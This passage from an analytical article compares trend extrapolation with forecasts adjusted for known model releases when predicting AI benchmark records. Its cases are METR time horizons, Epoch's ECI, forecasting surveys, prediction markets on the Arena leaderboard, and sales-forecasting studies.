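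If a model is available and its safeguards don't interfere, the remaining obstacle is evaluation lag. Epoch can sometimes avoid this lag by testing models before release, and its data include pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. When an evaluator has early access, a forecaster can expect a score soon after release, but the public often doesn't learn about that access until the results appear.

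METR's lag has been much longer. Its time-horizon log showed no new model between May and early September 2026, although Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June and Claude Opus 5 in July. METR did not replace its chart until November. Someone who forecast in May that strong new models would raise METR's published record by the end of August would have been wrong, even though the models were released by then.

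## How accurate have forecasts built on particular models been?

Forecasts built on particular models have a mixed record. The best forecasts for Claude Mythos Preview, which was a bigger advance than usual, were much closer to the actual result than the trend was. Forecasts for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5 were about as accurate as a plain extrapolation made on the same day, or slightly less accurate. These few cases all involve models that attracted a lot of attention, and no one set them up as a test. Most of the forecasts also covered only how well a model would score and left out the risk that it would not be released.

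### Two models that were out but unmeasured

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026. METR published time horizons for both on 20 February. Between those dates, a forecaster used published benchmark scores to try to predict METR's results.

The forecaster started from the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), added four newer benchmarks and re-estimated each model's capability from ten hard tests. The forecaster then fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using eight models whose horizons METR had already measured and giving the strongest up to twice the weight of the weakest. The line converts a new model's capability into an expected horizon.

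The estimate for Codex was close to 8.7 hours, the average guess of the forecaster's Twitter followers. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was far above the followers' 7.9 hours, mainly because the model had done very well on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. The forecaster didn't trust that result and settled on 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 for Codex.

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, according to a trader's comment on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?*. Its first estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex was about 6.5 hours, according to Aigazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex hits 6.5-hour task success horizon per METR analysis*. Both estimates fell after the March correction, which METR explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists the corrected values.

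The table compares these results with two trend forecasts for 5 February. Both start from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and add 73 days of growth at METR's January doubling times. Each forecast depends only on the release date, so it gives the same figure for both models released that day.

| 50% time horizon, in hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter followers' average | 7.9 | 8.7 |
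| Forecaster's own guess | 8.7 | 8.25 |
| Trend since 2023 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Trend since 2024 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| METR's first result | 14.5 | 6.5 |
| METR's corrected result | 12.0 | 5.8 |

All the forecasts were too low for Opus 4.6 and too high for Codex. Measured against METR's first results, the forecaster missed by an average of 0.54 doublings, the followers by 0.65, and each trend extrapolation by 0.58. Studying the two models' scores therefore improved accuracy by almost nothing compared with extending the trend line.

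Traders on Manifold did no better. Before METR published its result, they gave a 57% chance that the best model released by the end of February would have a horizon of 6 to 8 hours. One trader called this "the obvious bet to make based on current trends". The market gave only a 13% chance to the correct band, 8 to 16 hours. Its Brier score works out at about 1.15, worse than the 0.83 it would have earned by giving all six bands the same probability.

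These comparisons test predictions of METR's published estimates. They can't show who was closest to the models' true abilities, because all the forecasts in the table fall within METR's 95% intervals, which run from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and from 3.2 to 14.3 hours for Codex. Planned Obsolescence explains that METR had few very long tasks, and that for most of them it had estimated rather than measured how long people need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had just raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This cut the upper bound for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon, but the upper bound for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the estimate.

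### When developers choose which scores to publish

The forecaster's main worry was that companies publish the results that make a new model look best. Scores for Opus 4.6 were available on Terminal-Bench 2.0, ARC-AGI-2, GDPval-AA and SWE-bench Verified, but not on SWE-bench Pro, another coding test. Scores for Codex were available on Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Pro and Cybench. Terminal-Bench 2.0 was the only benchmark with available scores for both models, and Codex led there by 65% to 63%.

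Selective publication biases the estimate even if every score is accurate, because the statistical method treats missing scores as missing by chance. Suppose ten tests would each give a different estimate of a model's capability, scattered around the true value with a standard deviation of four ECI points. If the developer publishes only the best three, their average will be about 4.3 points too high. At Epoch's rough rate of five points per doubling of the time horizon, the predicted horizon would be about 80% too long.

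The bias would partly cancel out if developers had been equally selective with the older models used to fit the line, but many of the older scores came from independent evaluators. Donahue finds a gap of 6 to 11 points between capability scores based on developers' results and those based on others' results, and so uses developers' results almost throughout. Across 180 comparisons, Donahue finds that developers' scores are about 1.1 percentage points too high on average. On the ECI curve, an error of that size changes the capability score of a model scoring near 50% by roughly half a point or less, so the choice of tests can matter much more than exaggeration on any one of them.

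The forecaster's method was also sensitive to new data about other models. On 20 February, the day METR published, the forecaster added the many scores released with Google's new Gemini 3.1 Pro. These made ARC-AGI-2 look easier, so Opus 4.6's best result counted for less, and made SWE-bench Pro look harder, so Codex's best result counted for more. The forecast then put Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, but METR's results soon showed that Opus 4.6's time horizon was about twice as long as Codex's.

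The same calculation gave an estimate of 11 hours for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The forecaster thought this was too high as well, because Gemini 3 Pro had fallen 18.5% short of its estimate. Adjusting for a company's past results is reasonable, but only a few of each company's models had been measured. Anthropic's models had also tended to fall slightly short, until Opus 4.6 did much better than expected.

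### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and published many test scores, but no METR time horizon. METR published its result on 8 May, so forecasters had a month to predict it when they already knew a lot about the model.

Donahue fitted a line relating capability to time horizon for 14 models released since o1, and predicted a time horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success and 2.7 hours at 80%. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used AECI values read off a chart Anthropic had published, and predicted 40.3 hours at 50% and 5.5 hours at 80%.

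*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), which may have come out after METR's result, estimates a time horizon of 87 hours at 50% success. It interprets Anthropic's highest estimate of the speed-up as 8.6 months of ordinary progress in two months. At one doubling every three months, that is 2.86 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. But the article also puts the jump on Anthropic's chart at about eight points. If those points are equivalent to ordinary ECI points, the jump is 1.6 doublings, which gives 36 hours.

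For comparison, the trend forecasts below start from Opus 4.6's corrected horizons of 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, and add 61 days of growth. They use the same doubling times for both horizons because METR finds the two trends very similar.

| Forecast for Mythos Preview, in hours | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2023 | 16.6 | 1.6 |
| Trend since 2024 | 19.3 | 1.9 |
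| Donahue | 16 | 2.7 |
| From Anthropic's internal index | 40.3 | 5.5 |
| *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* | 87 | no forecast |
| METR's result for an early version | above 16 | 3.1 |

The 50% forecasts are impossible to grade because METR could say only that the horizon was above 16 hours. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* had warned of this, noting that METR's longest task took 30 hours and very few tasks took more than 16.

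The 80% result does allow a comparison. Donahue's forecast missed by 0.2 doublings. The slower trend was too low by 0.9 doublings and the faster one by 0.7, while the forecast from Anthropic's index was too high by 0.8. Both forecasters correctly expected Mythos to be well above the trend, but only Donahue came closer than both trend forecasts.

The 80% result also gives a rough check on the highest 50% forecasts. In Donahue's data, the 50% horizon is 4 to 6.5 times the 80% horizon for the six models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3 Codex, and about 10 times for Opus 4.6. Multiplying Mythos's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours by these ratios gives a 50% horizon of 13 to 20 hours, or 32 hours if Mythos resembled Opus 4.6. Forecasts of 40 and 87 hours therefore look too high for the version METR tested.

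METR may not have tested the version of Mythos that the forecasts were about. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* says that METR tested an early version from February or March, while Anthropic's index scores were for the version it announced in April. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests. If the April version was also better at software work, the 5.5-hour forecast may have been closer than it seems, and Donahue's may have been too low. The same article lowers the Mythos forecasts to 33.8 and 4.6 hours because Anthropic had recalculated its index using 11 tests instead of 25.

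A trend line's accuracy on past models can also overstate its accuracy on new ones. Donahue left out each of the 14 models in turn and predicted it from the others, with a typical error of 9%. The data usually includes both weaker and stronger models than the one left out, while a new flagship is often stronger than any model in the data. The line's prediction for Opus 4.6, then the strongest measured model, was about 25% too low.

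Forecasters also disagreed about how to interpret detailed information about a model. Anthropic reported that Mythos had passed a threshold equivalent to 40 hours of expert work on two of three research tasks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* infers from this that the model's horizon probably exceeded 40 hours. Donahue thinks the two measures can't be compared, because Anthropic's tasks were narrow and mostly rewarded making a program faster. In an online discussion on the day of the announcement, one person estimated an 80% horizon of 11 hours from the model's SWE-bench Verified score, and another guessed 2.5 to 4 hours from SWE-bench Pro.

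### What the expert panel expected

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of a larger group, which ran from 20 April to 11 May, while Mythos was in the news. AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and members of the public predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

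METR published the 3.1-hour result for Mythos three days before the survey closed. By then, most of the year's expected progress had already happened, and the public's median was already too low. For the experts' median to be right, the record would have to rise by less than 10% in the rest of the year. Even at METR's slowest doubling time, 196.5 days, the record would reach about 7 hours by the end of the year.

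On the day the survey opened, plain extrapolation gave higher values than the panel's median forecast. Starting from 1.5 hours, it gives 3.7 hours by the end of December at the doubling time since 2019, 5.8 hours at the rate since 2023 and 11 hours at the rate since 2024. The panel's median implies a doubling every 216 days, which is slower than any of these trends. The panel may still prove closer than the fastest trend, and METR's new tasks could change the measured values.

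When the survey opened, Mythos had been public for 13 days, and anyone could look up its developer's test scores. Panellists did not have METR's result and couldn't be sure that METR would measure a model without a general release. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't give their reasons, so it is unclear whether they relied on the trend, on Mythos or on neither. Given their medians, it is unlikely that many expected both that Mythos would reach 3 hours and that later models would keep improving at the usual pace.

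The experts and superforecasters were also cautious in their longer forecasts. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Extending the trend from 1.5 hours puts the horizon at eight hours in August 2027 at METR's slowest rate, and in March 2027 at the rate since 2023.

An earlier wave of the panel also underestimated progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 during that period, and the model scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

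That miss was smaller than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. The best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two.

A different survey provides better evidence on forecasters' reasons. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch read a few dozen written explanations and suspected two causes. Some forecasters stressed how hard the test was without extrapolating from its past scores. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would attract scrutiny. This second group adjusted for what they expected developers to do, which made their forecasts worse.

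### Waiting for GPT-5

Before GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, forecasters knew its name and approximate release date but had little evidence of how good it would be. Ryan Greenblatt published a forecast when he thought the release was between half a week and three weeks away. He expected GPT-5 to be good at software engineering but not far above the trend. He reached his median of 2 hours 45 minutes for its 50% time horizon by extending the fast trend of 2024 and 2025 from o3 and lowering the result slightly.

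GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so his forecast was 20% too high, or about 0.27 doublings. A forecast that repeated the existing record, 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, would have been 0.32 doublings too low. Extrapolating from o3 on the slower trend that METR had published in March, with a doubling every 207 days, gives 2 hours 14 minutes. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford also found the result very much in line with past trends.

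The near-perfect trend forecast was partly luck. METR found that GPT-5 would have reached 2 hours 41 minutes if faults in the tests had not caused some failures, which would have made Greenblatt's forecast almost exact. The slow trend also forecast poorly six months later, when it gave only 6.9 hours for Opus 4.6.

Extrapolation was less accurate on SWE-bench Verified. Someone replying to Greenblatt's forecast expected GPT-5 to score in the low 80s, because the record had been rising by about 3.5 points a month, but it scored 74.9%. *AI 2027* had projected 85% for the summer of 2025.

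OpenAI had also given forecasters a reason not to expect too much of GPT-5. The company had an experimental model that could perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, but in a statement quoted in a discussion on Redwood Research's site, it said that GPT-5 was coming soon and that it did not plan to release a model with that ability for many months. A GPT-5 forecast based on the Olympiad result would therefore have relied on evidence about a different model.

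The release had a larger effect on Greenblatt's long-range forecasts. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he explains that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps enough to reach an eight-hour horizon by August, because companies were expanding reinforcement learning and starting much larger training runs. Instead, the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024, and he thought even that faster rate might reflect a single jump when o3 came out.

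He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He also expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

A reader asked whether this was too much to conclude from one model. OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run and to compete on price, in which case it would be weak evidence of the best model the company could build. Greenblatt based his forecast on the whole year's results as well as GPT-5, but progress over the next six months was much faster than he expected. On METR's corrected scale, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 203 minutes. At his rate of one doubling every 170 days, the longest horizon would have reached 7.1 hours by 5 February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. The point estimates imply a doubling every 100 days, although the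 interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough to be consistent with his slower rate.

GPT-6 Astra would make a useful second case, but no one seems to have published a dated numerical forecast of its score before OpenAI released it. The ECI trend almost matched Astra's first score but was below the later, higher one. A forecaster who adjusted for Astra would have improved on the trend only by expecting a larger gain than usual, and only if forecasts were judged against the later score.

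## What do unscheduled releases do to each method?

A trend fitted to past records already includes the average effect of past surprises, because some of those records came from models that few people expected. A forecast built only from a list of expected models leaves out future surprises, so it will be too low on average unless the forecaster adds an allowance for models she hasn't heard of. The best evidence on how people react to a surprise comes from a survey that was open when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024.

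### Why a list runs low

Leaving unlisted models out of the release formula can only lower the forecast. Their term, exp(−λh(1 − G(x))), is at most 1, so removing it can only raise the estimated chance that the record stays at or below any given x.

The size of the error depends mostly on the length of the forecast window. In the invented sixty-day example, ignoring the unlisted model lowers the expected best score from 165.0 to 164.8, or from 162.6 to 162 if the developer cancels the scheduled model. The error is far larger over a year. A forecaster who should expect seven record-setting models, each worth two points, but counts only the three they can name would forecast a gain of 6 points instead of 14. Real lists can easily be that incomplete, since at most half of the ten known ECI records since August 2025 had a release date that the public knew a month ahead.

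A trend forecast can be too high or too low, because some windows have more surprise releases than usual and others have fewer. In the replay of the ECI, it was too high in seven of the eleven sixty-day windows and too low in four. A forecaster who has no scheduled releases listed and makes no allowance for unlisted models would predict that the current record stands. That forecast was too low in ten windows and exactly right in one, and it can be too high only if Epoch revises the scores.

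Extrapolating the trend has another advantage if companies become more secretive about upcoming releases. Some models that would once have been on the forecaster's list are then missing from it, so she has to raise λ, the arrival rate of unlisted models, to keep her forecast the same. The trend needs no adjustment because it never used the announcements. But extrapolating it assumes that record-setting models will keep arriving at about the same rate as before, with gains of about the same size.

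### After the surprise

After an unusually strong model arrives, a list-based forecast can start from the new record, but a refitted trend line moves only part of the way toward it. If the newest of thirteen evenly spaced records is 4 points above the old line, refitting raises the forecast for the next record by only 1.2 points. With six records, the forecast rises by 2.7 points.

The trend line can even be below a score that a model has already achieved. Claude Fable 5.2's ECI record of 174 was six points above Epoch's September trend line. Sixty days after the model's release, that line reaches only about 170, or about 173 if it is refitted to include GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. A forecaster would have to override the line and forecast at least 174. This would be true whether or not anyone had expected Fable 5.2.

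Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 ran into the same problem. In January, she published a median prediction on Planned Obsolescence of 169 for the highest ECI score at the end of the year. That is close to the record she cited, 154, plus a year's growth of 15.5 points. Fable 5.2 beat her median by five points with seven weeks of the year left, though Epoch's change of method may explain about one of those points.

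### Surprises that set no record

An unscheduled release changes the frontier score only if the new model beats the record. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, received enormous attention but did not set an ECI record. Failing to foresee it would not have made a forecast of the ECI frontier less accurate, though it might have made a forecast of the best open-weight model much less accurate.

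R1 was also less of a surprise than the reaction to it suggests. DeepSeek had released a preview in November 2024 and said an open version was coming, so a forecaster that December could arguably have treated R1 as a scheduled release without a date.

A model can matter on one measure and not on another. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, raised METR's published frontier but had no ECI score. A forecaster choosing λ therefore has to count only the surprise releases that would set a record on the measure in her question. Counting every model that makes the news would give far too high a rate.

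### A survey interrupted by o3

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran its survey with the AI Futures Project from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Respondents forecast AI progress by the end of 2025 and could skip any question. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report 421 respondents in *AI 2025 Forecasts*.

Most of the forecasters came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, according to Epoch AI. About three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The group was unusually optimistic about the pace of AI, so other forecasters might have reacted differently to the same news.

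OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, about three weeks after the survey opened, and published results months before developers could use the model. It reported a score of about 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The previous best was 2%.

The table gives the best score at the start of the survey, the later figure that Epoch lists, the median forecast of all respondents, and the outcome. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. The small change in RE-Bench's baseline was unrelated to o3.

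| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Later baseline | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

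On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts missed by about ten points on average, while repeating the starting scores would have missed by 40. The outcomes are less exact than they look, because the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks and OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

### More accurate, or just higher?

The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% was almost exactly right because it combined two groups that missed in opposite directions. Epoch AI finds that the median before o3's announcement was around 30% below the outcome and the median afterwards around 10% above it. These must be percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues note that o3's score of 24% had already beaten the earlier median. The two medians were therefore about 11% and 51%. The combined median would have been lower if more people had answered before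 the announcement.

On FrontierMath, the late respondents' forecasts were higher and much closer to the outcome. Trend extrapolation would not have helped the early respondents, because the benchmark was less than two months old and every model had scored 1% or 2%, so there was no trend to extend.

The other benchmarks make it harder to credit the late respondents with better judgement. Binksmith and colleagues found that forecasts made after the announcement were generally higher. The combined median was too low on Cybench, OSWorld and RE-Bench, so raising every forecast a little would have improved accuracy there without any better knowledge of the tests. Of the five benchmarks, only SWE-bench Verified had a combined median that was clearly too high. If late respondents were higher there too, they were probably less accurate.

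The respondents' final ranking is some evidence that answering late helped. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 of the ranked forecasters answered before o3 and 275 afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall and 8th among the early group, so only eight of the top 41 (20%) had answered early, compared with a third of everyone ranked. If timing had made no difference, the chance of so few early forecasters in the top 41 would be only a few per cent.

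But the ranking appears to cover the whole survey, including questions on company revenue and public opinion that had little to do with o3. Late respondents also had up to a month of other news to draw on. Cotra came third even though she registered her forecasts on 13 December, a week before the o3 announcement. She wrote afterwards that her forecasts had been too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

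People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than people who expected it later, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### What the respondents saw

Nobody assigned people to answer the survey before or after the announcement, so those who waited may have differed from those who answered at once. The organisers also updated the reference scores partway through, and some of those scores were misleading.

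o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified did not count under the survey's rules because OpenAI had taken the best of five attempts at each problem, and the question allowed only one. The best score that counted rose from 55% to 62% that December. A respondent who started from o3's score therefore had a baseline almost ten points too high. Others still started from 55%, which would have pulled the median down.

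The 24% on FrontierMath was OpenAI's own result. In Epoch AI's tests, which were used to resolve the forecasting question, o3 scored at most 18.7%. The late group's median forecast was about 27 points above OpenAI's figure. Adding 27 points to 18.7% instead would have given a forecast of about 46%, half as far from the outcome as the actual median.

The Cybench question gave respondents a baseline of 35%, although the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If they had added the 27-point gain they expected to the correct baseline, they would have forecast 72% and halved their error. Much of the remaining error may have arisen because, as Epoch suggests, some people failed to extrapolate past scores and others expected companies to hide high ones.

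Wrong baselines are a particular problem for release adjustment. Even a forecaster who hears about a new model immediately can be misled by its first scores if the developer used more attempts, spent more money or ran a different version of the test.

### Reading too much into one result

Another reason late respondents overestimated FrontierMath is that o3's surprise jump was not followed by equally large gains. o3 raised the best reported score by 22 points in one step, but the following year added only about 17 more.

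The Epoch researcher who reviewed the survey had made the same mistake. In May 2025 the researcher expected the best score to clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and later thought that even 75% had been a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems were labeled undergraduate level and half graduate level, so a model that could handle both would score about 75%. But these difficulty labels did not separate the problems models could solve from those they couldn't, partly because models sometimes guessed an answer from an informal argument. The researcher also attributed the error to updating too much in response to o3.

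A forecaster who sees a jump like o3's can guard against this by asking what she would predict if the jump were a one-off. She would start from the new level and add growth at the old pace. To expect further jumps, she would need separate evidence, such as a training method that developers have only begun to use.

Many respondents had allowed for large errors, and their 80% intervals were about as wide as they should have been, even with a surprise partway through. These intervals, which should contain the outcome about 80% of the time, did so 76.5% of the time on FrontierMath, 70% on Cybench and 86 to 87% on the other three benchmarks. But only about 130 to 150 people per question gave valid intervals, and they may have been the more careful forecasters.

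### The rest of the survey

Respondents did worse on questions about AI's effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

They also estimated whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Epoch counts all three as having happened. The average Brier score is 0.26, about what answering 50% every time would score. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no result.

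AI Digest and the AI Futures Project opened a survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. It asks about developments over the whole year, so nobody can score it fully until the year ends. It could provide another before-and-after comparison only if an important announcement fell during the short time it was open.

### Betting on a list of models

Traders on prediction markets can lose money if their list of models is incomplete. Several markets let them bet on what will top the text leaderboard of Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena.

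On the exchange Kalshi, a contract under the *TOPMODEL* rules names a specific model and pays only if that model ranks first at 10 a.m. Eastern time on the closing date. A contract under the *TOPAI* rules names an organisation and pays if any of its models holds first place alone on any day before the deadline. A company's new model can therefore make a bet on its predecessor lose without hurting a bet on the company.

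DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) gives monthly results for the named models on Kalshi and the companies on Polymarket, a rival exchange. DeFi Rate is a trade site that takes its data from both exchanges. The latest five months show how results can differ between the two designs.

| 2026 | Winning model on Kalshi | Winning company on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
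| June | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | Anthropic |
| July | None of those listed | Anthropic |
| August | Claude Opus 5 (max) | Anthropic |
| September | None of those listed | Anthropic |
| October | None of those listed | Google |

In three of the fifteen months from August 2025, all after June 2026, every model listed on Kalshi lost. Polymarket paid out on a company every month. The winning company stayed the same from one month to the next in twelve of fourteen cases, while the named model stayed the same in only about half.

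Even if every listed model loses in a given month, the winner may not be an unscheduled release. Kalshi decides which contracts to list and may leave out a well-known model. It can also add a new model in time, as it did with Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025 and which won that month's market. The leaderboard also lists some models more than once, under different settings, so a contract on one setting can lose to another setting of the same model without any unexpected release.

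A market can account for models it doesn't list by adding a contract for "Other", which serves the same purpose as λ in the release formula. An unofficial copy of Polymarket's *Best AI model on September 14?* from 5 September 2026 shows Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum setting at 66% and "Other" at 35%, with nine days to go. Some of that 35% was probably for other settings of Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released four days earlier.

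A contract on a whole brand does not depend on which version of the model comes first, and its price can be much closer to certainty. Robinhood's *Best AI this week* (2026) showed Claude at 98 cents on the dollar to lead on 10 August, about a week before that date. The two prices are for different weeks, so they are not directly comparable.

In principle, prices could show how likely traders think an unlisted model is to win. If a company's contract costs 90 cents and the contracts on its listed models add up to 70 cents, the difference implies roughly a 20% chance that one of its unlisted models wins. In practice, the exchanges check the leaderboard at different times and break ties differently, so the difference may partly reflect their rules. DeFi Rate warns against treating the sum of the listed Claude prices as Anthropic's odds.

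A forecaster should decide whether to predict the top model or the top company before choosing a method, as Google's position in late November 2026 shows. On 24 November, Google had the top three models on the text leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon, Argon and Neon, and Polymarket traders gave it a 97% chance of winning the month. It had launched Neon six days earlier. If Neon had overtaken Carbon, a forecast that Carbon would finish first would have been wrong even though Google still led.

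### How hindsight spoils the comparison

A fair test has to classify each release as scheduled or unscheduled by what was known on the day of the forecast. OpenAI's o3 is easy to misclassify in hindsight because its announcement fell on a scheduled date. In early December 2024, OpenAI said it would present something new on each of twelve working days, and it announced o3 on the last. But it had not said what it would present, and someone forecasting on 30 November did not know about the series.

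Treating o3 as a scheduled release would make release adjustment look more accurate than it was. That would mean scoring the early FrontierMath forecasts as if they could have used the o3 result, which would add about 20 points of accuracy that nobody could have had at the time.

Records of old forecasts can mislead readers about what forecasters knew at the time. Binksmith and colleagues list o3's 24% among the best scores at the end of 2024, next to the earlier 2%. A reader who assumed that every forecaster had seen the 24% would find an early forecast of 11% absurdly low, even though it was more than five times the best score known when it was made.

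Dropping a surprise release as an outlier distorts the trend. The record score on Epoch's ECI rose by 14.9 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Leaving out the 6 points that o1 added lowers the rate to 11.4, which reduces a sixty-day forecast by only 0.6 points but a one-year forecast by 3.5. An analyst may have good reason to expect no similar jump, but that expectation is itself a forecast and has to be made before the outcome is known.

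Removing whole windows also skews the measured bias, though less obviously. In the ECI replay, the March 2026 forecast was 2.5 points too low because GPT-5.5 Pro arrived in April with an unusually large gain. Without that window, the trend's average miss falls from 1.3 points to 1.2, which makes the method look slightly better, but its average overestimate rises from about 0.5 points to 0.85, because the removal drops the strongest month and keeps the windows with few new records.

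Forecasters can best guard against hindsight by publishing a list of expected releases before the forecast window opens, with the evidence for each model and the allowance for unlisted ones. For older forecasts, an analyst can classify releases using only material dated before the forecast, preferably without knowing which models later set records.

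## What has been found in other fields about adjusting forecasts for known events?

Researchers who study sales forecasting can compare extrapolated trends with forecasts adjusted for known events, a comparison that is missing for AI. Many companies use software to extend each product's past sales, then let staff adjust the forecast for events they know are coming, such as a promotion. The companies keep both forecasts, so researchers can check each one against actual sales. Staff adjustments have improved accuracy for only a little over half of products, and upward adjustments have often made it worse. Studies of technology costs instead show how well trends predict without any knowledge of coming products.

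### Sales forecasts at four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Judgmental adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often did harm. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction.

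*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, shows that most of the forecasts were weekly ones that a retailer's staff had left unchanged. Staff had adjusted fewer than 13,000, so the sample of adjusted forecasts is smaller than it sounds. All the forecasts were for the next week or month, about as far ahead as a near-term AI forecast.

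The table gives that version's results for the three manufacturers, which made drugs, food and cleaning products. Errors are percentages of actual sales, and the averages leave out the most extreme 2%.

| Adjustment | Forecasts | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |

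Across all 7,405 adjusted forecasts, the average error fell by 3.6 percentage points, the same gain that Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, an article on the same companies. This average combines a large gain from downward adjustments with a loss from upward ones. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the gain would have been more than 20 points if staff had made only the downward adjustments, but that figure seems to cover only the forecasts staff lowered. Averaged over all 7,405 forecasts, the gain would be about nine points.

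Upward adjustments reduced the median error but raised the average, so a minority of them must have gone badly wrong. Measuring errors as percentages of sales exaggerates this. A forecast can be at most 100% too low but several hundred per cent too high, so a few large overestimates can dominate the average. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, argue that many common error measures are unsuitable for judging adjustments to sales forecasts. On the ECI, a three-point miss counts the same in either direction, so upward adjustments would probably look less harmful.

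The staff were often right that a forecast needed raising, but they raised it too much. Before an upward adjustment, the software's forecast was typically about 10% too low, and afterwards it was about 9% too high. Halving every upward adjustment would probably have removed most of this bias. An adjustment in the right direction improves a forecast unless it is more than twice as large as it should be, so someone who is confident about the direction but not the size has good reason to keep the adjustment small.

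Small adjustments were also less likely to be in the right direction. Among upward adjustments, 74% of the larger half were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. For downward adjustments, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that staff made large changes only when they had reliable information, because a large mistake would attract their managers' attention. Many small changes seemed intended to show that someone had reviewed the forecast.

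This is a reason to ignore vague hints about a coming AI model, but not to reject every small adjustment. In the invented sixty-day example, the release formula raised the trend forecast only slightly, but that adjustment was very different from a tweak because it was based on specific information about timing and size.

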